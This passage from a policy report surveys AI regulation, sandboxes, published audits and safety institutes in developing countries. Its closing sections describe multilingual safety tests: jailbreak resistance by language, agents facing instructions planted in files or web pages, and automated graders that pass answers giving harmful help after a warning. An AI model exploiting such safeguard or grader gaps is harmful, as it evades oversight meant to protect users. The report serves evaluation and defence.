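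| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate, waiting in the Chamber of Deputies | Developers, distributors and organisations that use AI | Simpler duties, trial schemes | Data protection agency with sector regulators |
| Vietnam | Law in force since 1 March 2026 | Mainly providers, also developers and users | Help with assessment costs, free templates, trial schemes | Ministry of Science and Technology |
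| South Africa | Draft policy withdrawn in April 2026 | Unsettled | Start-up support and trial schemes proposed | New bodies proposed, existing regulators for now |

India's IT ministry decided against a general AI law for now. In its guidelines, it asks regulators to apply existing laws on matters such as consumer protection and data, and to fill gaps as they find them. It also suggests that a company's liability should depend on its role, the risk and the care it took. Earlier, in March 2024, the ministry had told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to the public. Start-ups protested, a minister explained that the requirement was meant for large platforms, and the ministry dropped it two weeks later.

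India's AI guidelines propose a coordinating group of officials, advised by experts and the country's safety institute, but no AI regulator. Enforcement therefore depends on bodies with very unequal resources. The Reserve Bank of India has experienced supervisors who can question a bank about its credit model, but a job applicant rejected by an algorithm has no equivalent body to turn to.

Critics object mainly that voluntary commitments do little for people whom AI has already harmed. Data protection law fills only part of the gap. India passed its data protection act in 2023 but didn't issue the detailed rules until November 2025. The rules give companies 18 months to meet the main duties, and the government can exempt its own agencies. India does make binding rules when it sees a specific danger, as in February 2026, when it required online platforms to label AI-generated content.

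Brazil's Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would go much further. It would ban some uses, require impact assessments for high-risk ones, and give people a right to an explanation and to challenge a decision. The maximum fine would be 50 million reais per violation, or 2% of revenue for a company. The data protection agency would coordinate enforcement, and regulators of banking, health and other sectors would supervise AI in their own fields. Brazil has begun to strengthen the agency before passing the law. In September 2025 the government gave it more independence and provided for 200 specialist posts.

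The bill has been stuck since then. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, put off a vote in June because the rapporteur had not finished his text and the Chamber first needed to talk to the Senate. The bill was still there in early November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described one of its most disputed parts, a duty on AI developers to pay copyright owners.

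Industry groups say the bill would burden innovation, and the copyright duty illustrates their concern. Maritaca, which adapts models to Portuguese, needs Brazilian newspapers and books more than an American competitor does. The Senate's text would help by taking a developer's size into account when setting payments, but developers would still bear the cost of negotiating with hundreds of publishers. Digital rights groups complain that the bill is too weak, because before the vote senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems.

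Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation, sets out three levels of risk. Providers classify their own systems and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of those at medium or high risk. High-risk systems need an assessment before use, which an outside body must carry out for systems on a special list. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reported that the government named 46 high-risk systems in July.

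The law counts anyone who fine-tunes a model and controls the method, data or parameters as a developer, with no minimum amount of compute. But a developer's main duties are to keep the system safe and respond when something goes wrong, while most of the paperwork falls on whoever offers the system under their own name. A Vietnamese version of Sunbird would have both sets of duties. If its translation chatbot counted as medium-risk, the organisation would have to file a classification, tell users they were talking to AI and answer officials' questions about how the chatbot worked. A version that diagnosed patients would probably need a full assessment.

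Vietnam also scales the regulator's work to risk. Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically, check medium-risk ones through reports and samples, and look at low-risk ones mostly after a complaint or an incident. If a country had 2,000 AI systems, 100 of them high-risk, and each inspection took five working days, inspecting every system annually would take about 45 full-time inspectors. Inspecting only the high-risk ones would take two or three. This reduction depends on providers classifying their systems honestly, since a provider can avoid an assessment by calling its system medium-risk. The ministry therefore has to spot-check the lower categories too.

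The law promises small companies free model documents, self-assessment tools, training and help with the cost of assessments, but does not specify how much of that cost the state will pay. At least 15 of its articles leave details to the government, which makes the law easy to update but hard to plan for. The ministry in charge of supervision is also responsible for developing Vietnamese technology, so the same officials may have to encourage a company and suspend its product. The law exempts AI used solely for defence and security. It also bans false content that could seriously harm public order, a phrase that officials in a one-party state could use against critics.

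South Africa's communications department published its draft AI policy on 10 April 2026. It withdrew the draft 16 days later, after readers found that the reference list included nonexistent works, apparently invented by AI. The department suspended four officials. The draft proposed seven new institutions: a commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson, a safety institute, a monitoring centre and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when nobody was clearly liable.

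The compensation fund is worth reconsidering, because it would help victims who could not prove which company was at fault. But legal commentators criticised the draft for leaving the division of responsibilities and the funding unclear, and seven institutions would have competed for the same few specialists. In the meantime, South Africa's data protection law limits important decisions that a computer makes alone, and the country's Information Regulator enforces it.

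### Supervised trials

A supervised trial, which most laws call a regulatory sandbox, lets a developer test a system with a regulator's oversight before selling it widely. The developer and regulator agree on a plan covering who will take part, how long the trial will last and what results would end it. In the EU, a developer that follows the plan in good faith is not fined under the AI Act but remains liable for harm to others. Vietnam's law lets officials count a trial's results towards the required assessment, or use them to reduce a company's other duties.

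Kenya approved M-PESA before any law covered it, which is a precedent for trying out AI systems before legislating. A trial can spare small AI developers some of the guesswork about what a regulator wants. It can also reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss, such as an X-ray tool's failure on the older machines in rural clinics.

There is still little evidence that AI trials work. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) described Vietnam's scheme for home-grown generative AI only in October, too recently for results. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering Britain's sandbox. The extra capital helps the start-ups and indicates investors' confidence, but it doesn't show whether customers were safer. Britain's financial regulator also has far more staff than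 most.

A trial with too few cases can make a poor diagnostic tool look good. If an X-ray tool is tested on 500 patients and 2% of them have tuberculosis, the trial contains only ten cases. A tool that detects 80% of cases would find eight on average, but one that detects only 60% would still find at least eight in about one trial in six. With 5,000 patients and 100 cases, the worse tool would almost never find 80% or more. Neighbouring countries could pool their patients to reach such numbers if they used similar machines and recorded results in the same way.

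Trials also take up regulators' time. If a health ministry has two people who understand machine learning and each trial occupies one of them for three months, they can run eight trials a year if they do no other work. The ministry then needs a fair way to choose among applicants, or the places will go to companies with connections there. It should also publish failures, so that a developer whose tool did badly in Ghana cannot start again in Malawi without regulators there knowing.

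### Phased deadlines and existing regulators

Later deadlines place little burden on a government but may harm patients and benefit claimants. Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (LuatVietnam, 2025) gives systems already in use 12 to 18 months to comply, with the longest period for health, education and finance. The extra time makes sense for companies in these fields, which have more to fix, but it leaves the most sensitive systems under the old rules the longest. Officials can still act in the meantime if a system poses a serious risk.

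The EU is more lenient with old systems. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares small firms from rebuilding products they have already sold, but it also gives companies a reason to rush a product out in November 2027 and then avoid improving it. A developing country could instead set a date by which every old system must comply, as the EU does for those that public authorities use.

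Existing sector regulators can often start sooner than a new AI authority. A medicines regulator that already approves X-ray machines knows the hospitals, has legal powers and can add questions about training data to its forms. Even the EU has moved in this direction, by transferring AI in machinery from the AI Act's main rules to its machinery law. Under Vietnam's law, each ministry is to set requirements for its own field. Small firms benefit only if this spares them separate inspections by, for example, the health ministry and the AI ministry.

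The approach leaves gaps where no strong regulator exists. In many countries, nobody supervises the software that employers use to choose staff. Public agencies are a harder case, because a welfare ministry that stops payments based on an algorithm's output may be the only body with the power to switch the algorithm off.

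## Checking AI systems where they are used

When a welfare ministry runs an algorithm that nobody else can switch off, an outside audit may be the only way to find out how often it errs. An audit is a structured, independent examination of a particular AI system in use or about to be used, with documented findings. State institutes' tests of frontier models cannot replace audits, because they do not show whether one ministry's software refuses benefits to people who qualify.

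### Auditing a hospital system step by step

Robot Laura is software that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals which patients are likely to get dangerously worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) is a full audit of the system by Eticas, which specialises in such audits.

Auditors begin by identifying the decision the system influences and the people it could harm. For Laura, the decision was which patient to check next, and the worst error was to rate a dying patient as low-risk. Laura calculates the risk from a patient's last five sets of vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen level. Its developers trained it to predict death in hospital, which is not quite the same as predicting that a patient will get worse, so if a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient,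 the alert counts as a false alarm.

The auditors then need data and access. Laura's developer took part voluntarily, according to the Inter-American Development Bank, and supplied 2,874 anonymised records from 2020. All the records came from one hospital in southern Brazil, so the auditors could not tell how Laura performed in the other 39 places. The records included each patient's sex and age but not race or income, so the auditors could not check for errors linked to either of those.

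Next they measure errors separately for each group. The auditors left out seven patients under 18 because there were too few to analyse, and compared Laura's predictions with what happened to the other patients.

| Patients | Deaths | Deaths that Laura missed | Alarms | Alarms followed by death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Women 18–39 | 12 | 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
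| Men 40–59 | 60 | 2 | 102 | 58 (57%) |
| Women 40–59 | 52 | 4 | 114 | 48 (42%) |
| Men 60 and over | 155 | 9 | 290 | 146 (50%) |
| Women 60 and over | 122 | 6 | 256 | 116 (45%) |

Laura missed only 23 of 421 deaths, but about half of its 818 alarms concerned patients who went home. The auditors concluded that Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39 and advised hospitals to warn their staff. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because Laura missed one of the 12 deaths in this group, and with so few deaths the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 38%. The auditors also cited the low share of correct alarms among these women, but 28 alarms for 12 deaths suggest that Laura overestimated their risk. Records from more hospitals would have helped more than further analysis of the same records.

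The auditors also have to find out what staff do with the output, because an alert is useless if nobody looks at it. The company's managers said that doctors did not usually interact with Laura's screen, and that some hospitals used it less than others. Each hospital's team also chooses the score that triggers an alert. The audited hospital used 0.069, which reflected how many alerts the team could handle more than extreme danger. A patient who scored 0.068 would not trigger an alert despite being about as ill as one who scored 0.070. The audit was weakest on how staff used the system, because the pandemic limited fieldwork and much of the evidence came from the company.

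Finally, the auditors publish their findings and the developer corrects the faults. Eticas recommended adjusting the model near the alert level, explaining its limits plainly to staff and patients, and improving the protection of patients' identities, which relied on bed numbers. Someone should then repeat the measurements, because a correction can create new errors.

### Fewer than twenty in ten years

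Published audits like this are rare. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched for second-party and third-party audits of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. A customer or funder typically commissions a second-party audit, while complete outsiders conduct a third-party audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade. By comparison, researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

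Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for Eticas, which did much of the work their paper counts. Eticas's commercial arm sells audits and could gain if funders required them, as the paper recommends. This possible gain is a reason to check the argument carefully, though few other organisations have enough experience to make it.

The paper names these audits in its strict sense:

| System | Who examined it | What the public got |
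|---|---|---|
| Robot Laura, Brazil | Eticas, for a development bank | Full report |
| Child-welfare scoring, unnamed Latin American country | Eticas, for a ministry | Nothing until the 2026 paper |
| Job matching, unnamed Latin American country | Eticas | No report |
| Teenage pregnancy prediction, Salta, Argentina | University laboratory | Published review |
| Face recognition, Buenos Aires | Experts appointed by a court | Findings in the court case |
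| Commercial face and speech services, India | Academics, in three studies | Research papers |

The total depends on what counts as an audit. Eticas has also done thirteen lighter assessments, and GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has published summaries of more than a dozen. Together these would exceed twenty if counted separately. The figures of twenty and 234 also cover different regions. For Latin America alone, five audits for 234 algorithms would be about 2%, and nobody knows how many of the 234 are still in use. The paper found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, so its main point holds under any of these definitions.

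The count also leaves out Brazil's government auditors. Correio da Manhã (2025) reports that the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public bodies, found faults in 13.2% of the refusals of social security benefits that officials made in 2023 and 10.94% of those that software made between January and May 2024. The software did slightly better, though the periods differ and it may have had easier cases. INSS, the social security institute, also examined 261 automatic refusals and traced 110 to applicants' inconsistent answers in extra fields on the form. An auditor who tested only the software might have missed this, because the software was processing the answers it received. Galdon Clavell and Magaard may not regard such software as AI, but audits matter just as much to people wrongly refused a pension.

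### The four faults in the child-welfare system

The child-welfare system scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources. Every month it gives local childhood offices in pilot areas a list of children to look at first. The international institution that had funded the system prompted an audit, and Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions responsible never released the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reported the findings six years later without naming the country.

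They describe four faults that recur in their work. Most of their detailed evidence comes from this one system, so it is hard to tell how common the faults are elsewhere.

One fault is training a model to predict whatever is easiest to predict. The system was supposed to find children whose rights were at risk, which no database records directly. Its developers tried five substitute measures and chose the one the model predicted best, entry into a programme that separates children from their families. Many mistreated children never enter such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency has never heard of them. The model therefore finds children who resemble the agency's past cases, and these may not be the children in most danger.

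Models also score people unlike anyone in their training data. The developers left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, but the system scores both groups every month. Many migrant children have no national identity number and are probably missing from the records.

Removing a sensitive fact from the data may not remove bias. The developers excluded indigenous status, but the model still rated non-indigenous children as high-risk at 78% of the rate for indigenous children. Facts such as parents' education and a town's income can carry much of the same information. The higher rate for indigenous children does not prove unfairness, since they may face more hardship, but leaving out indigenous status made the difference harder to monitor.

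The remaining fault is a performance claim that doesn't show how many alarms are false. Suppose a hypothetical test detects 80% of people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results if 1,000 people took the test in each of two places.

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
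| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 160 of 240, or 67% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

In general, the share of correct alarms is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of people who have the condition. A developer could truthfully report 67% from a specialist hospital and then sell the test to village clinics, where about six alarms in seven would be false.

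The child-welfare system's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1, which means that if you picked one child whom the agency had separated from the family and one whom it had not, the model would rate the first child as higher risk 94% of the time. But only about 3 children in 1,000 enter the separation programme. The system suggests alerts for the 5% of children it rates as highest risk, and this group included 73% of the separations. Among 100,000 children, the system would suggest 5,000 alerts and catch 219 of the 300 separations, so only about 4% of the alerts would be correct.

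Many of the other 4,781 families might still need help, and a visit from a social worker is much less serious than losing a child. But a social worker who believed the system was "94 percent accurate" would trust its alerts too much and might neglect the 81 children it had missed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of separations inflates the 0.94 score, and they want social workers to see the detection rate instead. Rarity alone doesn't change the score, so the score can be high even when nearly all the alarms are false. Social workers also need to know how many alarms are false.

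The job-matching audit covered a database of more than 25,000 job seekers, with records from 2018 to 2020. Eticas examined whether the algorithm treated job seekers fairly and whether anyone could explain its matches. The paper gives no error rates for the algorithm.

### Thirteen lighter assessments

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed thirteen AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific with FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ. The systems included landslide warnings in Rwanda, coffee yield estimates in Uganda and farming advice in Kenya and India. The teams behind the systems shared their documents, code and data, and answered questions from Eticas and local experts. Most of the assessments took place while the systems were at an early stage, and they were not full audits.

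Checking early made some faults easy to fix. Eticas advised the Ugandan coffee team to balance the numbers of men and women in its training data and to remove farmers' identities before publishing anything. In Rwanda it recommended adding population and building data, because a map based only on old landslides would not show where people had since moved. The farming chatbot's developers had worked hard to base its answers on reliable sources, but they had no organised defence against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a text to make a chatbot misbehave.

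Galdon Clavell and Magaard say they found something useful to correct in every system. But developers who followed the advice got no certificate, no advantage in winning public contracts and no better access to funding, so a team with a deadline could reasonably put the corrections off.

### Salta, Buenos Aires and Telangana

Cases that did not involve Eticas show what happens when the operator does not cooperate. In 2018 the governor of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, promoted a system to predict teenage pregnancies. Its developers said its predictions were right 98.2% of the time. The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) at the University of Buenos Aires studied the published method and reported "serious technical and conceptual errors" in *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019). According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the laboratory found contaminated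 training data. If the same records appear in both training and testing, a model can score well by memorising them.

The laboratory had to work from incomplete information. An article in the AI Incident Database says that the system's data covered ethnicity and income but not access to sex education or contraception. Officials would therefore have learned little about how to prevent pregnancies, even from a perfectly accurate model. An outside reviewer can find a fault like this without seeing any code.

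In Buenos Aires, the worst abuse of face recognition lay in how officials used it, which a test of how well the cameras matched faces would not have revealed. The city's cameras could legally search only for people on a national list of fugitives or named in a court order. Police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola in 2019 for a robbery in a place he had never visited, according to The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024). CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023), an account by one of the civil society groups that challenged the system in court, reports that the city police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people. Experts appointed by the court found records on 15,459 people who were not on the list of fugitives, and hundreds of deleted records.

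A judge ruled in September 2022 that Buenos Aires' use of its facial recognition system was unconstitutional, and an appeal court agreed in April 2023. The system could restart only after an independent audit and a privacy assessment. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that it was still off in early 2024 because the city and its opponents had not agreed how to audit it. The court told them to settle on a budget, a method and an institutional framework. By August 2026 the city still had not set up the required oversight commission, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*. The ruling against the capital did not stop similar systems from spreading in other provinces, as *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) describes.

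The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who qualifies for subsidised food and other welfare. It links records from different databases that seem to belong to the same person, even if the names or addresses are spelled differently. If it accepts records that are not similar enough, it may list somebody else's car as belonging to a poor family and wrongly classify the family as too rich for help. Journalists found people who had lost food or pensions this way. In November 2023 the state's High Court said that two of the women who had gone to court were eligible for food, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. A state official quoted in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* said that accuracy had improved and that staff personally checked cases where the system had overlooked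 someone eligible.

Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to find out how often Samagra Vedika was wrong. Telangana had bought the system from a private company, Posidex, and public agencies refused to disclose the code because it was proprietary. Amnesty instead planned to buy access to the general matching product behind the system, enter records of invented people and see which ones it confused. Journalists and other researchers had already used freedom of information requests to learn how the state arranged its data, which helped make the invented records realistic. But access was too expensive, and Amnesty never completed the audit. Even a successful test would have covered the general product rather than the version or settings that Telangana used.

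### Is money the main obstacle?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that developing countries lack audits mainly because nobody is required to pay for them. They think auditors would acquire the skills if they had steady work. Their best evidence is that once a funder asked for audits and assessments, Eticas completed them with small teams and modest budgets.

Brazil's AI plan shows how little governments may set aside for oversight. In August 2025 the country's science ministry, MCTI, put the plan's budget at R$23.23 billion for 2025 to 2029, including R$103.25 million (0.44%) for regulation and governance. The amount for audits is smaller still. An earlier government list assigned R$40 million to a centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, R$12 million to an observatory and R$0.5 million to guides on responsible AI. Most of the rest was for a policy advice network and participation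 in international debates.

A small percentage of the plan's budget could still be enough for audits, because they cost far less than the R$1.8 billion supercomputer the plan also includes. If each audit cost R$500,000, the transparency centre's budget would pay for 80, though it would also have to cover staff and research. Whether Brazil has enough money for audits depends on how many systems need one.

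A lack of skilled auditors is probably a bigger constraint than the authors suggest. They say their work is cheap because Eticas has learned from several hundred audits and assessments, so a new auditor in Kampala would need more time for each one. In one survey they cite, only 37% of people who described themselves as practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. Steady funding would let new auditors gain experience, but their first audits would be slower and worse.

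Access and publication matter at least as much as money and skilled auditors. With more money, Amnesty might have been able to buy the matching product, but not Telangana's own code and settings. In Buenos Aires, the parties could not agree on an audit even after a court ordered one. The child-welfare audit had money, skilled auditors and broad access to data, but its findings stayed secret for six years. In all three cases, the people who ran or commissioned the system could prevent an audit or hide its results.

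Brazil's Court of Accounts had the authority to overcome this. It could examine a public agency's refusals, report the error rates and give the agency 180 days to make changes. Other emerging scientific powers with strong state auditors could train them to examine AI, which might be quicker than waiting for a private auditing industry to develop. Where the state auditor is weak or depends on the government it examines, outside pressure matters more.

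### Audits as a condition of funding

That pressure could come from development banks, aid agencies and foundations. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that these funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year specifically on AI in developing countries, mostly through about a dozen institutions. As far as they know, none of these institutions makes an independent evaluation a binding condition of funding.

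They propose five conditions:

- The recipient agrees to independent evaluation throughout the project, in proportion to the system's power over people, and the project's budget pays for it.
- Evaluators measure what happens to people as well as how the model performs, with help from local communities and experts.
- Funders add AI risks to the checks they already make on projects and recipients.
- The contract requires publication before anyone knows the results.
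- Funders pay for test methods and data that work with any company's model.

Existing checks do not reliably catch AI risks. In July 2020 the Inter-American Development Bank approved a project for another Laura product, which helps screen emergency patients. The bank's project page, "Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)", lists it under Category C, for projects likely to have "minimal or no negative environmental and associated social impacts". That may have been right about pollution, but a screening error that sends the wrong patient home can do serious harm.

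The publication rule has some precedent in medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors began to require researchers to register trials before publishing them, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share that reported a benefit fell from 57% before compulsory registration to 8% afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to report. An AI developer could do the same if it can run several tests and publish only the best result.

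Audits could be too expensive for small projects, just as compliance checks can be for small firms. A $40,000 audit would have taken a quarter of the emergency project's $160,000 budget. Funders could pay for a short assessment of a crop-disease app and keep full audits for systems that affect medical care, welfare or policing. They could also let clinics use a tool under supervision until the audit is finished.

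A harder objection is that outsiders could control the audits. A bank in Washington could decide which of a ministry's systems need an audit, and a European company could decide what counts as fair. The ministry might then have to repeat the work for a second bank with different forms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want auditors in the countries concerned to have the skills and eventually do the work. Funders could help by accepting one another's audits, letting the recipient help choose the auditor, and paying local auditors to work alongside experienced ones. A national court of accounts could also do the audit if it is independent enough.

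Funders have no such leverage over systems that governments pay for themselves. India's national AI mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion, more than twice the authors' highest estimate of a year's dedicated AI aid for all developing countries. But governments could put the same conditions in their own purchasing contracts. Before buying Posidex's software, Telangana could have required the company to give auditors a test version, since it could still have lost the sale by refusing.

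If audits must be published, some governments might refuse them or turn to a lender with looser requirements. Publication could also reveal security flaws or personal data. A contract could allow a few months for repairs and let auditors remove private details, but still require them to publish the system's purpose, its error rates for each group and the corrections they recommended. Funders could reasonably be flexible with a government that rejected these terms for a crop-disease app, but they should not pay for a secret system that decides which families to investigate.

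## Safety institutes and shared testing across languages

A Kenyan bank's chatbot, a clinic's advice line and a ministry's website may all run on the same general-purpose model. If the model's safeguards are weak in Kiswahili, all three services share that weakness. Testing the model once is cheaper than waiting for three audits, and state-backed AI safety institutes do this testing. Britain and the United States founded the first two institutes in November 2023. Kenya is the only developing country in the international network that the institutes formed a year later.

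### What a country needs to test a model

Suppose Zambia's government wanted to know whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in Bemba, one of the country's main languages. It would need someone to write or translate the requests, access to the model, enough compute to run it, people who read Bemba to grade the answers, and an official who could act on a bad result.

Compute is the easy part of a test like this. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes testing a small open-weight model with 100 requests in six languages, which took about two hours on a consumer computer. Testing a closed model need not cost much more. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so 700 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $14.

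People's time costs more. The network's main language test used 699 questions and two models. If translating each question took five minutes, and two graders each spent three minutes on every answer, one language would take about 200 hours of work, or $2,000 at an assumed $10 an hour. Skills can also be scarcer than hardware. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AI for fetal ultrasound that used scans from hospitals in five African countries. Researchers in Spain did all the analysis on a single standard graphics card, while the African co-authors collected images.

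Testing whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen or attack a power grid is much harder. It takes specialists in biology and hacking, secure premises, and often a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. Governments have funded their institutes on very different scales, as these early announcements show. The currency conversions are rough.

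| Institute | Money announced | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million to start | 130 million |
| United States | $10 million in March 2024 | 10 million |
| South Korea | 10–20 billion won a year | 7–14 million a year |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | 8 million a year |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 7 million a year |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | 5 million a year |
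| India | ₹200 million, possible initial budget | 2 million |

Britain's safety institute has more than 100 technical staff. South Korea planned for at least 30, and Japan's institute has employed about 23. India's funding is less than 0.2% of its AI mission's budget and would not pay for a laboratory like Britain's. But the simpler test costs $2,000 a language, so the same money could pay for testing in all 22 of India's official languages about fifty times.

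Most safety institutes have little power to act on what they find. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. A Zambian institute would have no such power over a Californian company, but it could tell Zambian ministries which chatbots not to buy.

### The joint test in ten languages

The network began with a trial run in late 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The general-knowledge questions, which did not test safety, came in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

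A larger exercise in early 2025 tested safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results, which the network first published in June 2025. The institutes translated English questions into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new questions. They covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute put the questions to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model graded the answers as acceptable or not, then people who knew each language graded them again, and the human grade counted where the two differed.

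On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak questions. There is a great deal of Japanese text online, so a shortage of training data cannot fully explain these results.

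| Language | Human and automated graders disagreed on | What the human graders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% of answers | Weak protection against jailbreaks, many replies in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model replied in English over 75% of the time, and some replies made no sense |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Warnings followed by partial help |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Refusals with poorer explanations than in English |
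| French | 8.3% | Average safety within about 1 point of English |
| Korean | 6.7% | Vague answers on Korean matters |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | Gaps of up to 31 points between the two models |
| Malay | 5% or less | Drift into Indonesian or English |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | No clear difference from English in safety |
| English | 5% or less | Weaker than other languages on privacy |

Vij and colleagues call the two models Model A and Model B and do not reveal which is which, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between them could not use the Kiswahili result, the finding most useful to it. They wanted to improve test methods rather than rank products, and anonymity may make developers more willing to cooperate. But the institutes didn't need the developers' permission in this case, because anyone could already download both models.

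The scores are rough because they come from one run per language, some languages had only part of the questions, and one person graded all the Telugu answers. Much better models have also replaced the two that were tested.

### Agents in nine languages

In July 2025 the institutes moved on to agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led separate tests of hacking. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Malay and Cantonese were no longer included.

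An agent passed if it refused a malicious task, ignored a harmful instruction planted in a file or web page, or completed a harmless task safely. Averaged across languages, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. These scores reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not finish a harmless task, which happened in about 30% of such tasks in English. English was slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but only one of the two agents did better in English. With 156 tasks, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

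Two other models graded the agents. They disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language, which was far more often than in the earlier test. The models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the automated graders classed the request as harmless.

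### What translated questions and automated graders miss

A translated question may no longer test the same thing. Vij and colleagues describe an English request to forge someone's handwriting that became, in Malay, a much more innocent request to copy it. Another question tested whether a model would help users infringe the copyright in a T. S. Eliot poem, but the Cantonese graders were applying Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired, so a helpful answer did no harm.

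Translated tests also leave out dangers that nobody thought of in English. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports an example from Malawi that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at a summit event in New Delhi in February 2026. A pregnant woman there may say that her waters have broken using a phrase that literally means she has thrown away water. A health chatbot that misses the meaning will not send her to a clinic. An English test question about broken waters would not reveal this fault if its translator did not know the local phrase. Even one language may need several tests. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub told the same audience that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak Kiswahili very differently.

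Singapore asked people to test AI models for problems related to their own cultures. In November and December 2024, more than 350 participants from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific probed four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's web page *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. This approach can find insults that translators might not think to include in a test. It is less useful for comparing countries, because some groups may be better than others at provoking the models.

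Automated graders can read thousands of answers overnight, but they often accept as safe an answer that opens with a warning and then gives harmful help. One grader classed a Kiswahili answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. A grader trained mostly on English text may miss such a phrase, and it has even less training text to draw on when an answer mixes two languages.

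High overall agreement can hide these failures. When the Japanese institute compared human and automated verdicts on 400 of one model's answers, the two agreed 95% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. But people had found only 30 unacceptable answers, and the automated grader missed 19 of them. An institute with little money could still use such a grader if native speakers checked every answer it flagged and a random sample of those it passed. Here, a sample of 100 passed answers would have contained about five unacceptable ones, enough to show that the grader was missing many of them.

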